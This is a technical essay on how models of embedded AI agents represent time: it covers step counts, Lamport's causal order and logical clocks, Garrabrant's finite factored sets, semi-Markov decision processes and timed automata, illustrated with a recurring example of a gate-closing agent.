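
Suppose the world runs the gate agent's three-step decision in this way, with one other transition after the first step and 40 after the second. The decision then takes 44 transitions of the world, and a wagon can move during 41 of them. The relation sets no limit on these gaps. An agent whose steps are a million transitions apart also satisfies the definition, so the modeller still has to count the transitions on the path to find the decision latency. The relation also pairs only control states, so the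 intervening transitions can alter the agent's data.

A computer can check for a simulation embedding efficiently, and checking for a weak one should be little harder, since it means finding a path instead of a single arrow. But both checks test only for the particular program $A$. No algorithm can decide in general whether $M$ contains any program that computes the same function as $A$, because no algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function. Testing for one particular program is partly an advantage when time matters, since two programs for the same function can differ greatly in speed.

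### What a part can compute

Orseau and Ring give as a reason for having the environment run the agent that the environment as a whole computes at least as much as any agent inside it. This does not imply the much stronger claim that an embedded agent must always be slower than the world it deals with.

An embedded agent cannot, in general, simulate the whole world exactly and faster than the world runs. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) gives a version of the argument. A computer that predicts the exact state of the universe has to simulate everything in it, including itself, and the simulated computer has to do the same, without end. A simulation that took as long as the real events would be correct but useless as a prediction.

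A description can be much shorter than the thing it describes, so a model of an agent need not be as big as the agent. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent, which cannot fit inside the agent's head. That argument applies to a model that stores every detail separately. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses Kleene's recursion theorem, a result about programs that refer to themselves, to prove that a system capable of universal computation can contain a complete theory of itself. It adds that such a system may be deterministic without being predictable. MIRI also allows that an agent might know the true physics and initial conditions of its world but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

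Such an agent lacks time. *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* compares the agent to a program that represents an infinite sequence by a rule and computes each entry only when it is needed. In the same way, a small data structure can represent a larger world that contains it. Some queries to this model have no computable answer, and others take longer to answer than the agent has to decide.

An agent can still outpace the part of the world it has to deal with. An agent that filled most of a finite grid would perform more cell updates per step than everything outside it. Shortcuts also help. The agent with the heart can multiply the threat's distance by four instead of simulating its 400 steps of approach.

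Without a shortcut, the agent's advantage depends on how isolated the other part is. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the Game of Life to show why. A cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours. Its state after two steps depends on the 24 cells around it, and the area grows with each further step.

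Suppose the agent with 40,401 cells wants to predict a region of 10 by 10 cells 50 steps ahead. All its cells do useful work, and it needs 100 of its own cell updates to simulate one. If walls shield the region, the agent has to simulate 5,000 updates, which takes about 12 steps, roughly a quarter of the 50 steps it is predicting. If anything can enter from outside, the agent has to start from a square of 110 by 110 cells and simulate 215,700 updates. This takes about 534 steps, so the prediction comes far too late.

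### Objections to the formula

In *Embedded World-Models*, MIRI's Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring's definition relies on a kind of super-intelligent designer, who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. An embedded agent cannot step outside the universe to think about how to think. They do not draw out the consequence for time, which is that the environment cannot start until the designer has searched all programs of up to $\tilde l$ bits. The formula therefore removes the turns between agent and environment, except for a very long one before step 1.

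Orseau and Ring partly anticipate this. They write that only the programmers exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are themselves part of the environment. They also count the outside view as an advantage. An agent that works out the consequences of its own actions has to reason about itself. Their formula avoids this by scoring every possible agent and selecting the best, which reasons about itself only as far as that is useful. This works as a way of scoring agents, just as a chess rating can measure players' skill without being a guide to playing. But Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of how an agent inside the world should form its beliefs, which the formula does not provide.

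Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) raises a more practical difficulty. Hibbard praises the framework because it can express any way of embedding an agent in its environment, but it makes no assumption about what the agent observes, so it gives no method for calculating $\rho$. Orseau and Ring write that they "greatly lack insight" into $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in. Hibbard concludes that the framework cannot be the basis of a solution.

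In Hibbard's own proposal, an agent should be able to judge whether extra computing power would be worth having. It cannot do this by simulating what it would decide with that power, because the simulation would be slow and the environment would keep changing while it ran. Hibbard therefore has the agent learn a model of itself. The agent looks back over its past actions, calculates how much utility followed each one, and learns to predict that value for the actions open to it now. If its decisions improved after it acquired more memory, the improvement shows up in the record, and the agent does not have to calculate it in advance. Hibbard argues that this self-model is not circular, because an agent with limited experience and resources learns only an approximate one. The approach needs relevant experience, so an agent that has never had a faster processor has little to learn from.

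Wyeth and Hutter (2025) reach a similar assessment to Hibbard's. In the most extreme version of the framework, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape. They say this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but it makes so few assumptions that they are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

Wyeth and Hutter study a much smaller change to AIXI. AIXI predicts its percepts and treats its actions as inputs from outside. Joint AIXI instead treats actions and percepts as a single sequence that one program might be producing, so its own actions become evidence about which program is running. This can make its predictions worse, even in an environment that just returns each action as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct series of percepts shrinks towards zero, while the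 probability that AIXI's model assigns stays above a fixed positive level. Those sequences are adversarially chosen, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether Joint AIXI would ever produce one. They also prove that rescaling the probabilities of Joint AIXI's model to add up to one is enough for the model to learn any deterministic environment.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* observes that Wyeth and Hutter meant Joint AIXI to illustrate how embedding fails, not to be a good solution. It could not be a good solution for questions of time. Although Joint AIXI is uncertain about which process produces its actions, those actions are never late, because actions and percepts still alternate and the calculation between them takes no time.

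### Limited agents in an unlimited world

Lewandowski and colleagues study how an agent inside the environment can learn with limited resources, a question these objections leave open. Their environment is universal, meaning it can run any algorithm, and local, meaning the same rule applies everywhere and depends only on a finite neighbourhood. The Game of Life has both properties. The agent is an automaton that occupies finitely many cells, some for input, some for output and some for its internal state.

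Lewandowski and colleagues recover the loop of observation and action that is implicit in Orseau and Ring's formula. They prove that if the agent's internal state after $k$ environment steps depends only on its present internal state and its input cells, the agent behaves exactly like a policy with memory that receives observations from a partly visible environment and acts on it. One update of the agent takes $k$ environment steps, so $k$ is the speed ratio. The condition is demanding because the number of cells that can influence the agent usually grows with $k$, so a slow agent needs either more input cells or better shielding from its environment.

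The environment is unbounded and the agent is finite, so no agent can produce every sequence of inputs and outputs. Earlier work on continual learning imposed such limits by hand, for example by capping the agent's memory. Here they follow from the agent being embedded in its environment, and even a larger agent has them. The result limits which behaviours an agent can produce, but not how long it can take to produce them.

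To measure how well an agent uses its capacity, Lewandowski and colleagues define its interactivity over the next $T$ steps as

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past}).$$

Here $K$ is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The strings record the agent's inputs and outputs. An agent that repeats one action forever scores low because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past.

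Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest interactivity an agent can reach depends on its capacity. They also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal under a version of interactivity that an agent can estimate from its own prediction errors. They propose that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting, but call this thesis speculative. Interactivity does not measure promptness, since an agent could behave in complex and predictable ways and still finish its defence three steps after the glider arrives.

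Tests of the estimated version used neural networks running on ordinary computers. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity and reached higher levels when they were larger, especially when they had more layers. Networks with the usual nonlinear layers collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Each agent observed only its own actions, so nothing outside it changed while it was computing.

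## Causal order without a common clock

The models so far put every event into a single sequence of steps. Even in a cellular automaton, all cells update at the same tick, however far apart they are. Real machines have no such shared tick: a robot's camera, processor and motors each run at their own pace, and each receives information from the others only through signals that take time to arrive. A causal order, which needs no shared tick, places one event before another if the first could have influenced the second, and leaves all other pairs unordered.

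### Two processes and one timeline

*Against Time in Agent Models* (Wentworth, 2022) argues in four steps that models of embedded agents should represent time as causal order, without a common clock.

1. An embedded agent consists of parts that are spread out in space and work in parallel, and so does its environment.
2. Each part performs its own steps in a definite order, but nothing guarantees an order between steps in different parts.
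3. No single timeline can represent such a system.
4. A model should therefore use a partial order, which allows some pairs of events to have no order.

Wentworth supports the third step with a common bug in programs that run in parallel. A database field contains "foo", and a cache is supposed to hold the field's latest value. Process 1 overwrites the field with "bar" (W1) and then writes "bar" to the cache (C1). Process 2 reads the field (R2) and then copies that value to the cache (C2). There are six ways to interleave these four operations while keeping each process's operations in order.

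| Order of steps | Process 2 reads | Cache at the end |
|---|---|---|
| W1, C1, R2, C2 | bar | bar |
| W1, R2, C1, C2 | bar | bar |
| W1, R2, C2, C1 | bar | bar |
| R2, W1, C1, C2 | foo | **foo** |
| R2, W1, C2, C1 | foo | bar |
| R2, C2, W1, C1 | foo | bar |

In the fourth case, the cache ends up out of date. Both programs do what their code specifies, so checking each one separately won't reveal the bug.

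The proof that one timeline is not enough uses three of the steps. W1 is not guaranteed to come before or after R2, so a single timeline can only place them at the same time. The same is true of C1 and R2. But then W1 and C1 would also be at the same time, which is false because process 1 always performs W1 before C1.

This proof shows only that no single timeline fits every possible run. Each of the six runs is itself a valid timeline, so a modeller could keep the shared state and add a random choice of which process moves next. This gets unwieldy, though, because two processes with ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings, whereas a partial order needs only the two lists of ten steps.

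Wentworth proposes representing the agent and environment together as a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each node is a self-contained local computation, with arrows leading to the nodes that use its result. The agent is a region of this graph. Its boundary with the environment is roughly a Markov blanket, a set of nodes whose values, once known, leave nothing more to learn about the inside from the rest of the outside. Wentworth calls this not quite right but a good starting point.

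The shared-step model is a special case of a causal graph. In the Game of Life, each cell at each tick is a node with nine incoming arrows, from its own previous state and those of its eight neighbours. Other graphs need not have ticks, and events in different parts of the agent may then have no order relative to each other. There may therefore be no single state of the whole agent at the moment it decides. The modeller has to locate where a decision begins and ends before measuring its latency, as with Orseau and Ring's formula.

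### The relation "happened before"

Computer scientists had this theory long before agent foundations took it up. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) considers processes that communicate by sending messages. A system counts as distributed if message delays are not negligible compared with the time between events in a single process. By this definition, a robot can be a distributed system, and so can a single computer, with its processor, memory and input-output channels as separate processes.

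Lamport builds the relation "happened before", written →, from three rules. It holds between two events only where the rules require it.

1. Each event happened before all later events in its own process.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. The relation carries over along chains, so *a* → *b* and *b* → *c* together give *a* → *c*.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, meaning that neither could have affected the other. Concurrent events need not be simultaneous, and an hour may separate them.

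Lamport's idea of causal order came from special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first and all agree only on which events can causally affect which. In a later note on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, he recalls that Paul Johnson and Bob Thomas had already used timestamps on messages to keep copies of a database consistent. Because he knew relativity, he realised that their timestamps needed to respect causal order and that their algorithm sometimes violated it. His relation orders two events only if a chain of actual messages connects them, whereas in relativity it is enough that a signal could have travelled between them.

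A logical clock assigns a number $C(a)$ to each event so that the numbers respect the order:

$$a \to b \;\Rightarrow\; C(a) < C(b)$$

An ordinary counter in each process is enough to give every event a lower number than any event it could have affected. A process raises its counter between events and attaches the current value to every message. When a message arrives, the receiver moves its counter past both its own value and the attached one. However, a lower number cannot also guarantee that one event could have affected the other. Two successive events in one process can both be concurrent with a third event elsewhere, and under that guarantee all three would need the same number, even though the counter rises between the first two. Wentworth used this argument 44 years later.

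Vector clocks make it possible to tell from two events' timestamps whether one happened before the other. Each process keeps a list with one entry per process and raises its own entry at each event. A message carries the sender's list, and the receiver takes the larger value in each position before raising its own entry. Event *a* happened before event *b* exactly when the lists recorded at the two events differ and no entry in *a*'s list is larger than the matching entry in *b*'s.

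### A camera, a planner and a gate

Suppose three machines now do the gate agent's work. A camera beside the track photographs a wagon twice and sends both pictures to a planner. The planner recognises from the first picture that the wagon is forbidden and tells the gate to close. The gate records each wagon that passes and each command that arrives. Each list in the last column gives the entries for the camera, planner and gate, in that order.

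| Event | Lamport's clock | Vector clock |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$: camera sends first picture | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| $c_2$: camera sends second picture | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| $p_1$: planner receives first picture | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| $p_2$: planner sends "close" | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| $p_3$: planner receives second picture | 4 | (2, 3, 0) |
| $g_1$: a wagon passes the gate | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| $g_2$: gate receives "close" | 4 | (1, 2, 2) |

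The first picture led to the command along the chain $c_1 \to p_1 \to p_2 \to g_2$, and the vector clock entries never decrease along it. The second picture and the gate's closing are concurrent, because the picture's vector clock, (2, 0, 0), has the larger first entry and the closing's, (1, 2, 2), has the larger second and third. Their Lamport numbers, 2 for the picture and 4 for the closing, are not enough to show this. If the second picture shows that the planner misread the label, the gate has closed without that information. Of the 21 pairs of events in the table, 12 are ordered and 9 are concurrent.

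Lamport's numbers can still produce a complete sequence if a fixed ranking of the processes breaks ties. If the ranking is camera, planner, gate, the sequence is $c_1, g_1, c_2, p_1, p_2, p_3, g_2$. This is useful because every machine can compute the same sequence and act on it. But other numberings that respect the partial order give other sequences, and as Lamport points out, the events themselves determine only the partial order.

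*Logical Clocks*, a set of course notes from Temple University, lists two drawbacks of vector clocks: the timestamps are large, and the designer has to know in advance how many processes there are and which ones. Programmers of a computer network can know this, but an embedded agent usually can't, because it is smaller than its environment and doesn't know every part of the environment that may send it something.

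A further difficulty for an embedded agent is that influence can travel by routes the clocks do not record. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The second request may get the lower number, because the computers have no record of the call. The wagon in the table may carry influence in the same way. If the wagon that passes at $g_1$ is the one in the first picture, it passed the camera before it reached the gate, yet the vector clocks make $c_1$ and $g_1$ concurrent. Lamport gives two remedies. One is to bring the missing information into the system, for example by having the friend ask for a number higher than the first request's. The other is to use synchronised physical clocks. Unrecorded routes are the normal case for an embedded agent, since almost anything in its environment can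 carry influence from one place to another.

### Inferring an order from statistics

Lamport's definition requires a record of messages. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) tries to infer an order without such a record, from how variables depend on each other.

Garrabrant starts with a finite set of possible outcomes. A variable is any way of sorting the outcomes into groups. A factorization is a collection of variables, called factors, such that every combination of their values picks out exactly one outcome, as a row and a column pick out one square of a chessboard. The history $h(X)$ of a variable $X$ is the smallest set of factors from which one can work out the value of $X$. Two definitions follow:

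$$X \text{ is orthogonal to } Y \iff h(X) \cap h(Y) = \varnothing$$

$$X \text{ is before } Y \iff h(X) \subseteq h(Y)$$

The paper's main theorem connects these histories to data. In the theorem's simplest form, two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution under which the factors are independent.

Garrabrant's smallest example uses two bits and whether they are equal, and it fits the gate well. Suppose a log lists, without times, whether each wagon was forbidden and whether the gate was closed to it, in the following proportions.

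| | Gate open | Gate closed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted wagon | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Forbidden wagon | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Let $K$ be the wagon's kind (permitted or forbidden), $G$ the gate's position (open or closed), and $M$ whether that position was wrong. The gate was wrong for 10 percent of the permitted wagons and 10 percent of the forbidden ones, so $K$ and $M$ are independent. It was wrong 31 percent of the time when closed but only 3 percent of the time when open, so $G$ and $M$ are dependent.

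If the independence of $K$ and $M$ is not a coincidence, their histories share no factor. $G$ and $M$ together determine $K$, so every factor in $h(K)$ belongs to $h(G)$ or $h(M)$. None belongs to $h(M)$, so all of $h(K)$ lies in $h(G)$. Exchanging $K$ and $M$ shows that all of $h(M)$ lies in $h(G)$ too. Since $M$ varies, $h(M)$ contains at least one factor, and that factor is in $h(G)$ but not in $h(K)$. Therefore $h(K)$ is a strict subset of $h(G)$, so the wagon's kind $K$ comes strictly before the gate's position $G$.

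A third recorded variable can extend the order. Suppose an alarm responds imperfectly to the gate's position, and the wagon's kind and the gate's mistakes give no further information about the alarm once the position is known. Then, by Garrabrant's second example, the wagon's kind comes before the gate's position, which comes before the alarm.

The usual method of inferring causes, due to Judea Pearl, starts from a given list of variables. With only $K$ and $G$ on the list, the data fit an arrow in either direction. Adding $M$, a function of the other two, settles the direction, but Garrabrant says Pearl's method lacks tools for variables that largely determine each other. Garrabrant and Wache (2024) explain in *Factored space models* that, in general, no causal graph for such variables implies exactly the independences that hold in the data. Their models allow some variables to be exact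 functions of others at any level of detail. An agent needs this to represent both "the planner decided" and the thousands of processor steps that made up the decision in one model.

The inference fails in some simple cases. If half the wagons were forbidden and the gate was wrong half the time, each of the four proportions would be 0.25 and any two of the three variables would be independent. The argument above would then imply that the gate's position comes both after $M$ and before it. Garrabrant acknowledges that the framework has no reasonable way to handle this distribution. The framework also covers only finite sets so far, although Garrabrant hopes an infinite version could describe continuous time.

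"Before" may also not refer to time here. Garrabrant suggests it can equally mean that one concept is more basic than another. In the example, $M$ comes before the gate's position, even though the gate must have a position before it can be in the wrong one. The relation is closer to an order of derivation, which often agrees with the order of events. Garrabrant sees an advantage in this for agents that predict the results of their own decisions. The prediction is a coarser variable than the result, so it can come before the decision and the result after it, without a loop.

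### Objections to the graph

One reader replied to *Against Time in Agent Models* that an ordinary causal model cannot represent Wentworth's own example. In a causal model, the value of a node depends on its parents (the nodes with arrows leading to it) and on independent random noise. In the example, what process 2 reads depends on whether process 1 has already written, which is a matter of timing. The reader added that if any node in the environment may read what the agent has written, no simple boundary screens the agent off. The reader later wrote that they had probably misunderstood, and that Wentworth does intend a causal model without such a dependence but does not propose how to build one.

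The modeller can build one in two ways. The first is to draw a separate graph for each run, as Lamport does. If the database counts as a process, an arrow leads from W1 to R2 only in the three runs where process 2 reads "bar". Each graph is accurate, but it describes a run that has already happened, and an agent choosing between actions needs a model of runs that haven't happened yet.

The alternative is a single graph for all runs, with an extra node for the timing. The result of R2 then depends on W1 and on whether W1 came before R2. This restores an ordinary causal model, but the extra node contains the timing information that the graph was supposed to leave out.

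A single graph can also run into loops. Suppose two robots approach a narrow passage from opposite ends, and each checks whether the other has entered before entering itself. Robot A's check may depend on robot B's entry, and robot B's check may depend on robot A's entry. With arrows for both possibilities, the graph has the loop

$$\text{A checks} \to \text{A enters} \to \text{B checks} \to \text{B enters} \to \text{A checks}.$$

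No actual run contains this loop, because at least one robot checks before the other has entered. The modeller has to split the nodes into cases by which robot was first.

Another reply suggests that reality may be worse than Wentworth assumes. Some hardware has weakly consistent memory, so the results of parallel operations may not fit any interleaving. For example, suppose two fields X and Y both start at 0. One process writes 1 to X and then reads Y, while the other writes 1 to Y and then reads X. In every interleaving, the last of the four operations is a read that comes after both writes, so at least one process must read 1, but on such hardware both can read 0.

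According to the reply, this can happen because a write to memory consists of more than one event. A processor issues the write, and the other processor can see it only some time later. If both processors issue their writes and then read before either write becomes visible, each reads 0. The example therefore counts against timelines of whole operations, including the set of six timelines for the database, but it is compatible with a partial order of finer events. It also counts against the idea that a modeller can identify a program's self-contained computations by looking at the program. A third reply is that the problem matters less for agents than for programmers, because physical reality at the lowest level has causes and effects but nothing resembling reads and writes of named fields.

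### Counting arrows

Given only the causal order, the obvious way to estimate how much faster the environment runs than the agent is to count arrows. Suppose a wagon moves four cells from the camera to the gate, and the modeller draws each move as one arrow. Over the same stretch, the agent's chain from the picture to the gate's motor has three arrows, $c_1 \to p_1 \to p_2 \to g_2$. This suggests a ratio of four environment steps to three agent steps.

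But that number depends on how finely the modeller divides the graph, just as earlier ratios depended on the length of an environment step. Lamport allows an event to be the execution of a subprogram or of a single machine instruction. If the modeller replaces the one arrow from $p_1$ to $p_2$ with the 40,000 instructions the planner executes between them, the agent's chain has 40,002 arrows and the ratio falls to about 0.0001. Even the order can change with the choice of events. Lamport notes that "receiving a message" can mean setting a bit to signal its arrival or running the program that handles it, and a computer need not handle messages in the order they arrived.

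In a cellular automaton, all cells share a clock, and every arrow leads from one tick to the next. Any two chains between the same two nodes therefore have the same number of arrows, and that number measures the time between the nodes. Without a shared clock, arrows can take different amounts of time, so a chain of 40,000 arrows may take less time than a chain of four.

A speed ratio requires a common unit and a definite set of environment steps that take place during an agent step. In the table of events, the planner deliberates between $p_1$ and $p_2$. The wagon's passage $g_1$ is concurrent with both, so it may have happened before, during or after the deliberation. If the gate had recorded a hundred wagons before the command arrived, all hundred passages would be concurrent with both $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the causal order would be the same whether none, some or all of them fell within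 the deliberation. The planner could narrow the range of possible counts by exchanging messages with the gate during the deliberation. If the gate's reply reached the planner before $p_2$, any wagon that passed between the gate receiving the message and sending the reply must have passed during the deliberation.

Lamport makes the same point with a diagram in which dashed lines join equal clock readings in different processes. Bending or straightening these lines gives another valid picture of the same events, and without physical clocks there is no way to decide which picture is better. One practical consequence, according to Temple University, is that logical clocks are useless for timeouts because they do not measure elapsed time.

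That matters for default actions because, when the planner has sent nothing, the order of events does not show whether it has crashed or is still computing. Lamport observes that without physical time, a failed process cannot be distinguished from one that is pausing between events. The gate can still follow a rule such as "close after three wagons without a command", which only requires it to count its own events, but whether three wagons give a working planner enough time to answer depends on durations.

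A similar gap exists in general relativity, where, under mild conditions, the causal order of events determines the geometry of spacetime except for its local scale. For example, two spacetimes can have the same causal order while the distances and durations in one are twice those in the other. Causal set theory, an approach to quantum gravity, supplies the scale by assuming that spacetime consists of discrete elements and that the number of elements in a region measures its volume. The length of the longest chain of elements between two events then approximates the time a clock would measure if it moved freely from one to the other.

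In causal set theory, counting elements measures spacetime volume because the theory treats the elements as physical and gives each the same average volume. Splitting one element into two would therefore describe a different spacetime. But a node of a computation can be split into 40,000 just to describe the same computation in more detail, so the number of nodes doesn't measure duration until someone specifies how long each one takes.

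### When durations decide the order

The missing durations limit what we can learn from a causal order, and they can also determine which order occurs. Suppose the wagon reaches the gate 400 milliseconds after the camera sends the first picture. The picture takes 50 milliseconds to reach the planner, and the command takes 40 milliseconds to reach the gate and close it. If the planner needs 300 milliseconds, the gate closes at 390 milliseconds and the wagon stops. The planner's verdict has then influenced the wagon, so the graph contains a chain of arrows from the verdict to the wagon.

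If the planner needs 320 milliseconds, the gate closes at 410 milliseconds, after the wagon has passed. The command goes out at 370 milliseconds, 30 milliseconds before the wagon arrives, but does not affect it. The verdict and the wagon's passage are now concurrent. All three machines run the same programs on the same inputs in both cases, but a 20-millisecond difference in one machine's timing removes a causal link.

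This is a race, meaning that the outcome depends on which of two processes gets there first. Lamport describes one among computers that share a resource, such as a printer. Process 1 sends a request for the resource to a central scheduler and then sends a message to process 2, which responds by sending its own request. The first request happened before the second. But if the first request takes 30 milliseconds to arrive, while the message and the second request together take 15, the scheduler grants the second request before the first arrives.

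If one request happened before another, Lamport's solution grants it first, however slow the network is. Each process stamps its requests with its logical clock, sends them to all the others, and keeps a queue of requests. It takes the resource only when its own request is first in the queue and it has received a message with a later stamp from every other process. However, every process has to wait for the slowest message, and if one process fails, the whole system halts.

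An embedded agent can use such a method among its own parts, so that the camera, the planner and the gate agree on the order of their messages, but it can't make the environment take part. A wagon does not join a queue or wait for acknowledgements, so the difference between 300 and 320 milliseconds of planning can still determine whether the verdict affects it.

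## Clock time and discrete steps

Clock time adds durations to a model, in seconds or some other unit that a physical process can measure. Durations let a modeller state requirements that neither an order nor a count can express. *Timely Coordination in a Multi-Agent System* (Gonczarowski, 2012) gives the example of a company that stores customer data on two servers. At first, one server is only a backup and must never update before the main server. This is a requirement on order, and the backup can meet it by waiting for a message from the main server.

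Later both servers deal with customers, and the company wants them to update within 100 milliseconds of each other. Later still, it proposes that server 2 update at most 100 milliseconds after server 1, and server 1 at most 300 milliseconds after server 2. Waiting for messages is no longer enough, because a message may arrive too late. Gonczarowski proves that the servers cannot meet mutual limits of this kind without a guarantee on how long messages take.

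### A deadline of 2.5 seconds

Suppose a wagon will reach a gate in 2.5 seconds, the agent needs four steps to decide whether to close it, and the gate closes instantly. The agent shares its processor with other programs, so each step takes between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds. Before the wagon arrives, the agent completes at least two steps, since the third could end as late as 2.7 seconds, and at most six, since the seventh cannot end before 2.8 seconds. The four-step decision takes between 1.6 and 3.6 seconds, so the step count alone does not determine whether the agent decides in time.

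If the step lengths vary independently and every length in the range is equally likely, the decision has a 37 percent chance of being ready in time.

A clock helps the agent use its time better. Suppose that after two steps the agent can either take two more steps to reach a careful decision or apply a rough rule that takes one. If made in time, a careful decision is worth 10 and a rough one is worth 6. A late decision is worth nothing.

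| After two steps, the agent | Average value |
|---|---|
| always continues | 3.7 |
| always applies the rough rule | 5.9 |
| checks a clock and then chooses | 6.3 |

With a clock, the agent should continue only if the first two steps took less than about 1.15 seconds. An agent that only counts its steps can't follow this policy, because its count is two however long those steps took.

### Transitions with random durations

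A fixed-step model makes its next transition when the interval ends, while an event-driven model makes it when something happens. The textbook chapter *Designing Agents* describes the event-driven approach as implicitly dividing continuous time into discrete moments, since there can be a next moment whenever the state changes.

The standard event-driven model for decisions is the semi-Markov decision process. Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, define it by the probability that, after the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the next transition comes within $\tau$ seconds and leads to state $s'$. One way to write this probability is as a product:

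$$Q(\tau, s' \mid s, a) = T(s' \mid s, a)\, F(\tau \mid s, a, s')$$

$T$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$, as in a model without durations. $F$ is the probability that the transition takes at most $\tau$ seconds, given that it leads to $s'$. In the example, the state is the number of steps completed, so without $F$ the model would only count steps. $T$ is 1 for the next number, and $F$ rises steadily from 0 at 0.4 seconds to 1 at 0.9 seconds.

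A process is Markov if its present state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. A semi-Markov process has this property only at the moments when it changes state. Between changes, the prediction also depends on how long the process has been in its current state. For example, if every step lasts between 0.4 and 0.9 seconds, a step that began 0.8 seconds ago will end within 0.1 seconds, while one that has just begun will last at least 0.4. In earlier semi-Markov models, the agent could act only when the state changed. *A sojourn-based approach to semi-Markov Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds this elapsed time to the state, which lets the agent also act between changes.

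As in the shared-step model, the modeller has to split a slow decision into stages, but here each stage also needs a duration. The wagon keeps moving while the agent decides, and it may enter a new cell 0.3 seconds into one of the agent's steps. The state then has to record how long each unfinished activity has lasted.

### Timed automata

A timed automaton uses several clocks for this. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) defines the automaton in four parts.

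- A finite set of locations, one of which is the starting point.
- A finite set of clocks, which are variables that all increase at the same rate.
- Edges between locations. Each edge has an action, a condition on the clocks called a guard, and a list of clocks that it resets to zero.
- An invariant for each location, which is a condition that the clocks must meet while the automaton is there.

A state is a pair $(\ell, v)$ of a location and the current clock values, and it can change in two ways:

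$$(\ell, v) \xrightarrow{\;\delta\;} (\ell, v + \delta) \qquad\qquad (\ell, v) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} (\ell', v')$$

On the left, $\delta$ seconds pass and every clock advances by $\delta$, provided the invariant holds throughout. On the right, the automaton instantly takes an edge whose guard is true.

Two clocks are enough for the four-step decision. Clock $x$ returns to zero after every step and has the guard $x \geq 4$ and the invariant $x \leq 9$. Clock $y$ is never reset, and the wagon arrives when $y = 25$. Both clocks count tenths of a second because the definition allows only whole numbers in the conditions.

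Larsen and Zimmermann illustrate the value of durations with a box on a conveyor belt. The box passes through four stations in a fixed order: a starting position, a drill, a painting station and a piston. It stays at each station for 8 to 10 seconds. A controller has to make the piston kick the box while it is at the last station, but the command takes effect only 13 or 22 seconds after the controller issues it.

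The box reaches the piston at most 20 seconds after arriving at the drill and leaves it at least 24 seconds after, so a 22-second command issued when the box arrives at the drill always succeeds. If the box instead stays between 6 and 10 seconds at each station, it may reach the piston as late as 20 seconds after arriving at the drill or leave as early as 18, so no delay measured from that arrival is safe. If the controller waits until the box arrives at the painting station, the safe period is from 10 to 12 seconds later, and the 13-second command misses it. Larsen and Zimmermann conclude that no strategy can guarantee success in this case. Both versions have the same order of stations and number of moves, so the solvable and unsolvable problems would be identical in a model without durations.

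Here the uncertainty about each stay is a range and not a probability, so the question is whether a strategy works in every possible case. Answering it can be expensive. Without delays, the time needed to decide whether a winning strategy exists can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. With delayed commands, the time bound for Larsen and Zimmermann's algorithm is doubly exponential, and the algorithm requires a limit on how many commands can be pending at once. They prove that without such a limit no algorithm can solve the problem in general. (They delay the agent's actions and not its observations, but Martin Fränzle and his co-authors have argued that the two are equivalent.)

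### When steps and seconds are interchangeable

If every step lasts exactly $\delta$ seconds, step $k$ ends at time $t = k\delta$, and any deadline in seconds converts into a deadline in steps. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, call $k$ the algorithmic time and $t$ the physical time. They also prove that, in a smoothly changing world, an agent that chooses an action every $\delta$ seconds and holds it until the next choice follows nearly the same path as one that adjusts its action continuously, provided $\delta$ is small. At any given time, the gap between the two paths is at most proportional to $\delta$, although the bound grows exponentially with time.

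Steps of random length also allow an exact conversion if every wait has an exponential distribution. The chance that a wait ends in the next instant then doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted, so the state doesn't need to include that elapsed time. A process with such waits is a continuous-time Markov chain.

Some of its states may last longer than others on average. Uniformisation removes this difference by adding events that change nothing. Let $q_{ij}$ be the rate at which the chain moves from state $i$ to state $j$, and let $\lambda$ be a rate at least as high as the total rate of leaving any state. In the new chain, events come at rate $\lambda$ in every state, and each event leads from $i$ to $j$ with probability

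$$P_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}}{\lambda} \ \text{ for } i \neq j, \qquad P_{ii} = 1 - \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{q_{ij}}{\lambda}.$$

The number of events in $t$ seconds then follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda t$, whatever states the chain passes through. The probability of being in state $j$ after $t$ seconds, starting from $i$, is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} e^{-\lambda t}\frac{(\lambda t)^n}{n!}\,(P^n)_{ij}.$$

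Here $P^n$ describes what happens in $n$ steps, and the Poisson factor gives the probability that exactly $n$ steps fit into $t$ seconds.

Suppose an agent completes an average of two steps per second when its processor is free and one when it is busy, with exponential waiting times between steps. With $\lambda = 2$, every event completes a step when the processor is free, and each event has a one-half chance of completing one when it is busy. An average of five events occur in 2.5 seconds. The probability that the four-step decision finishes within that time is 73 percent if the processor stays free and 24 percent if it stays busy, the same as in the original chain.

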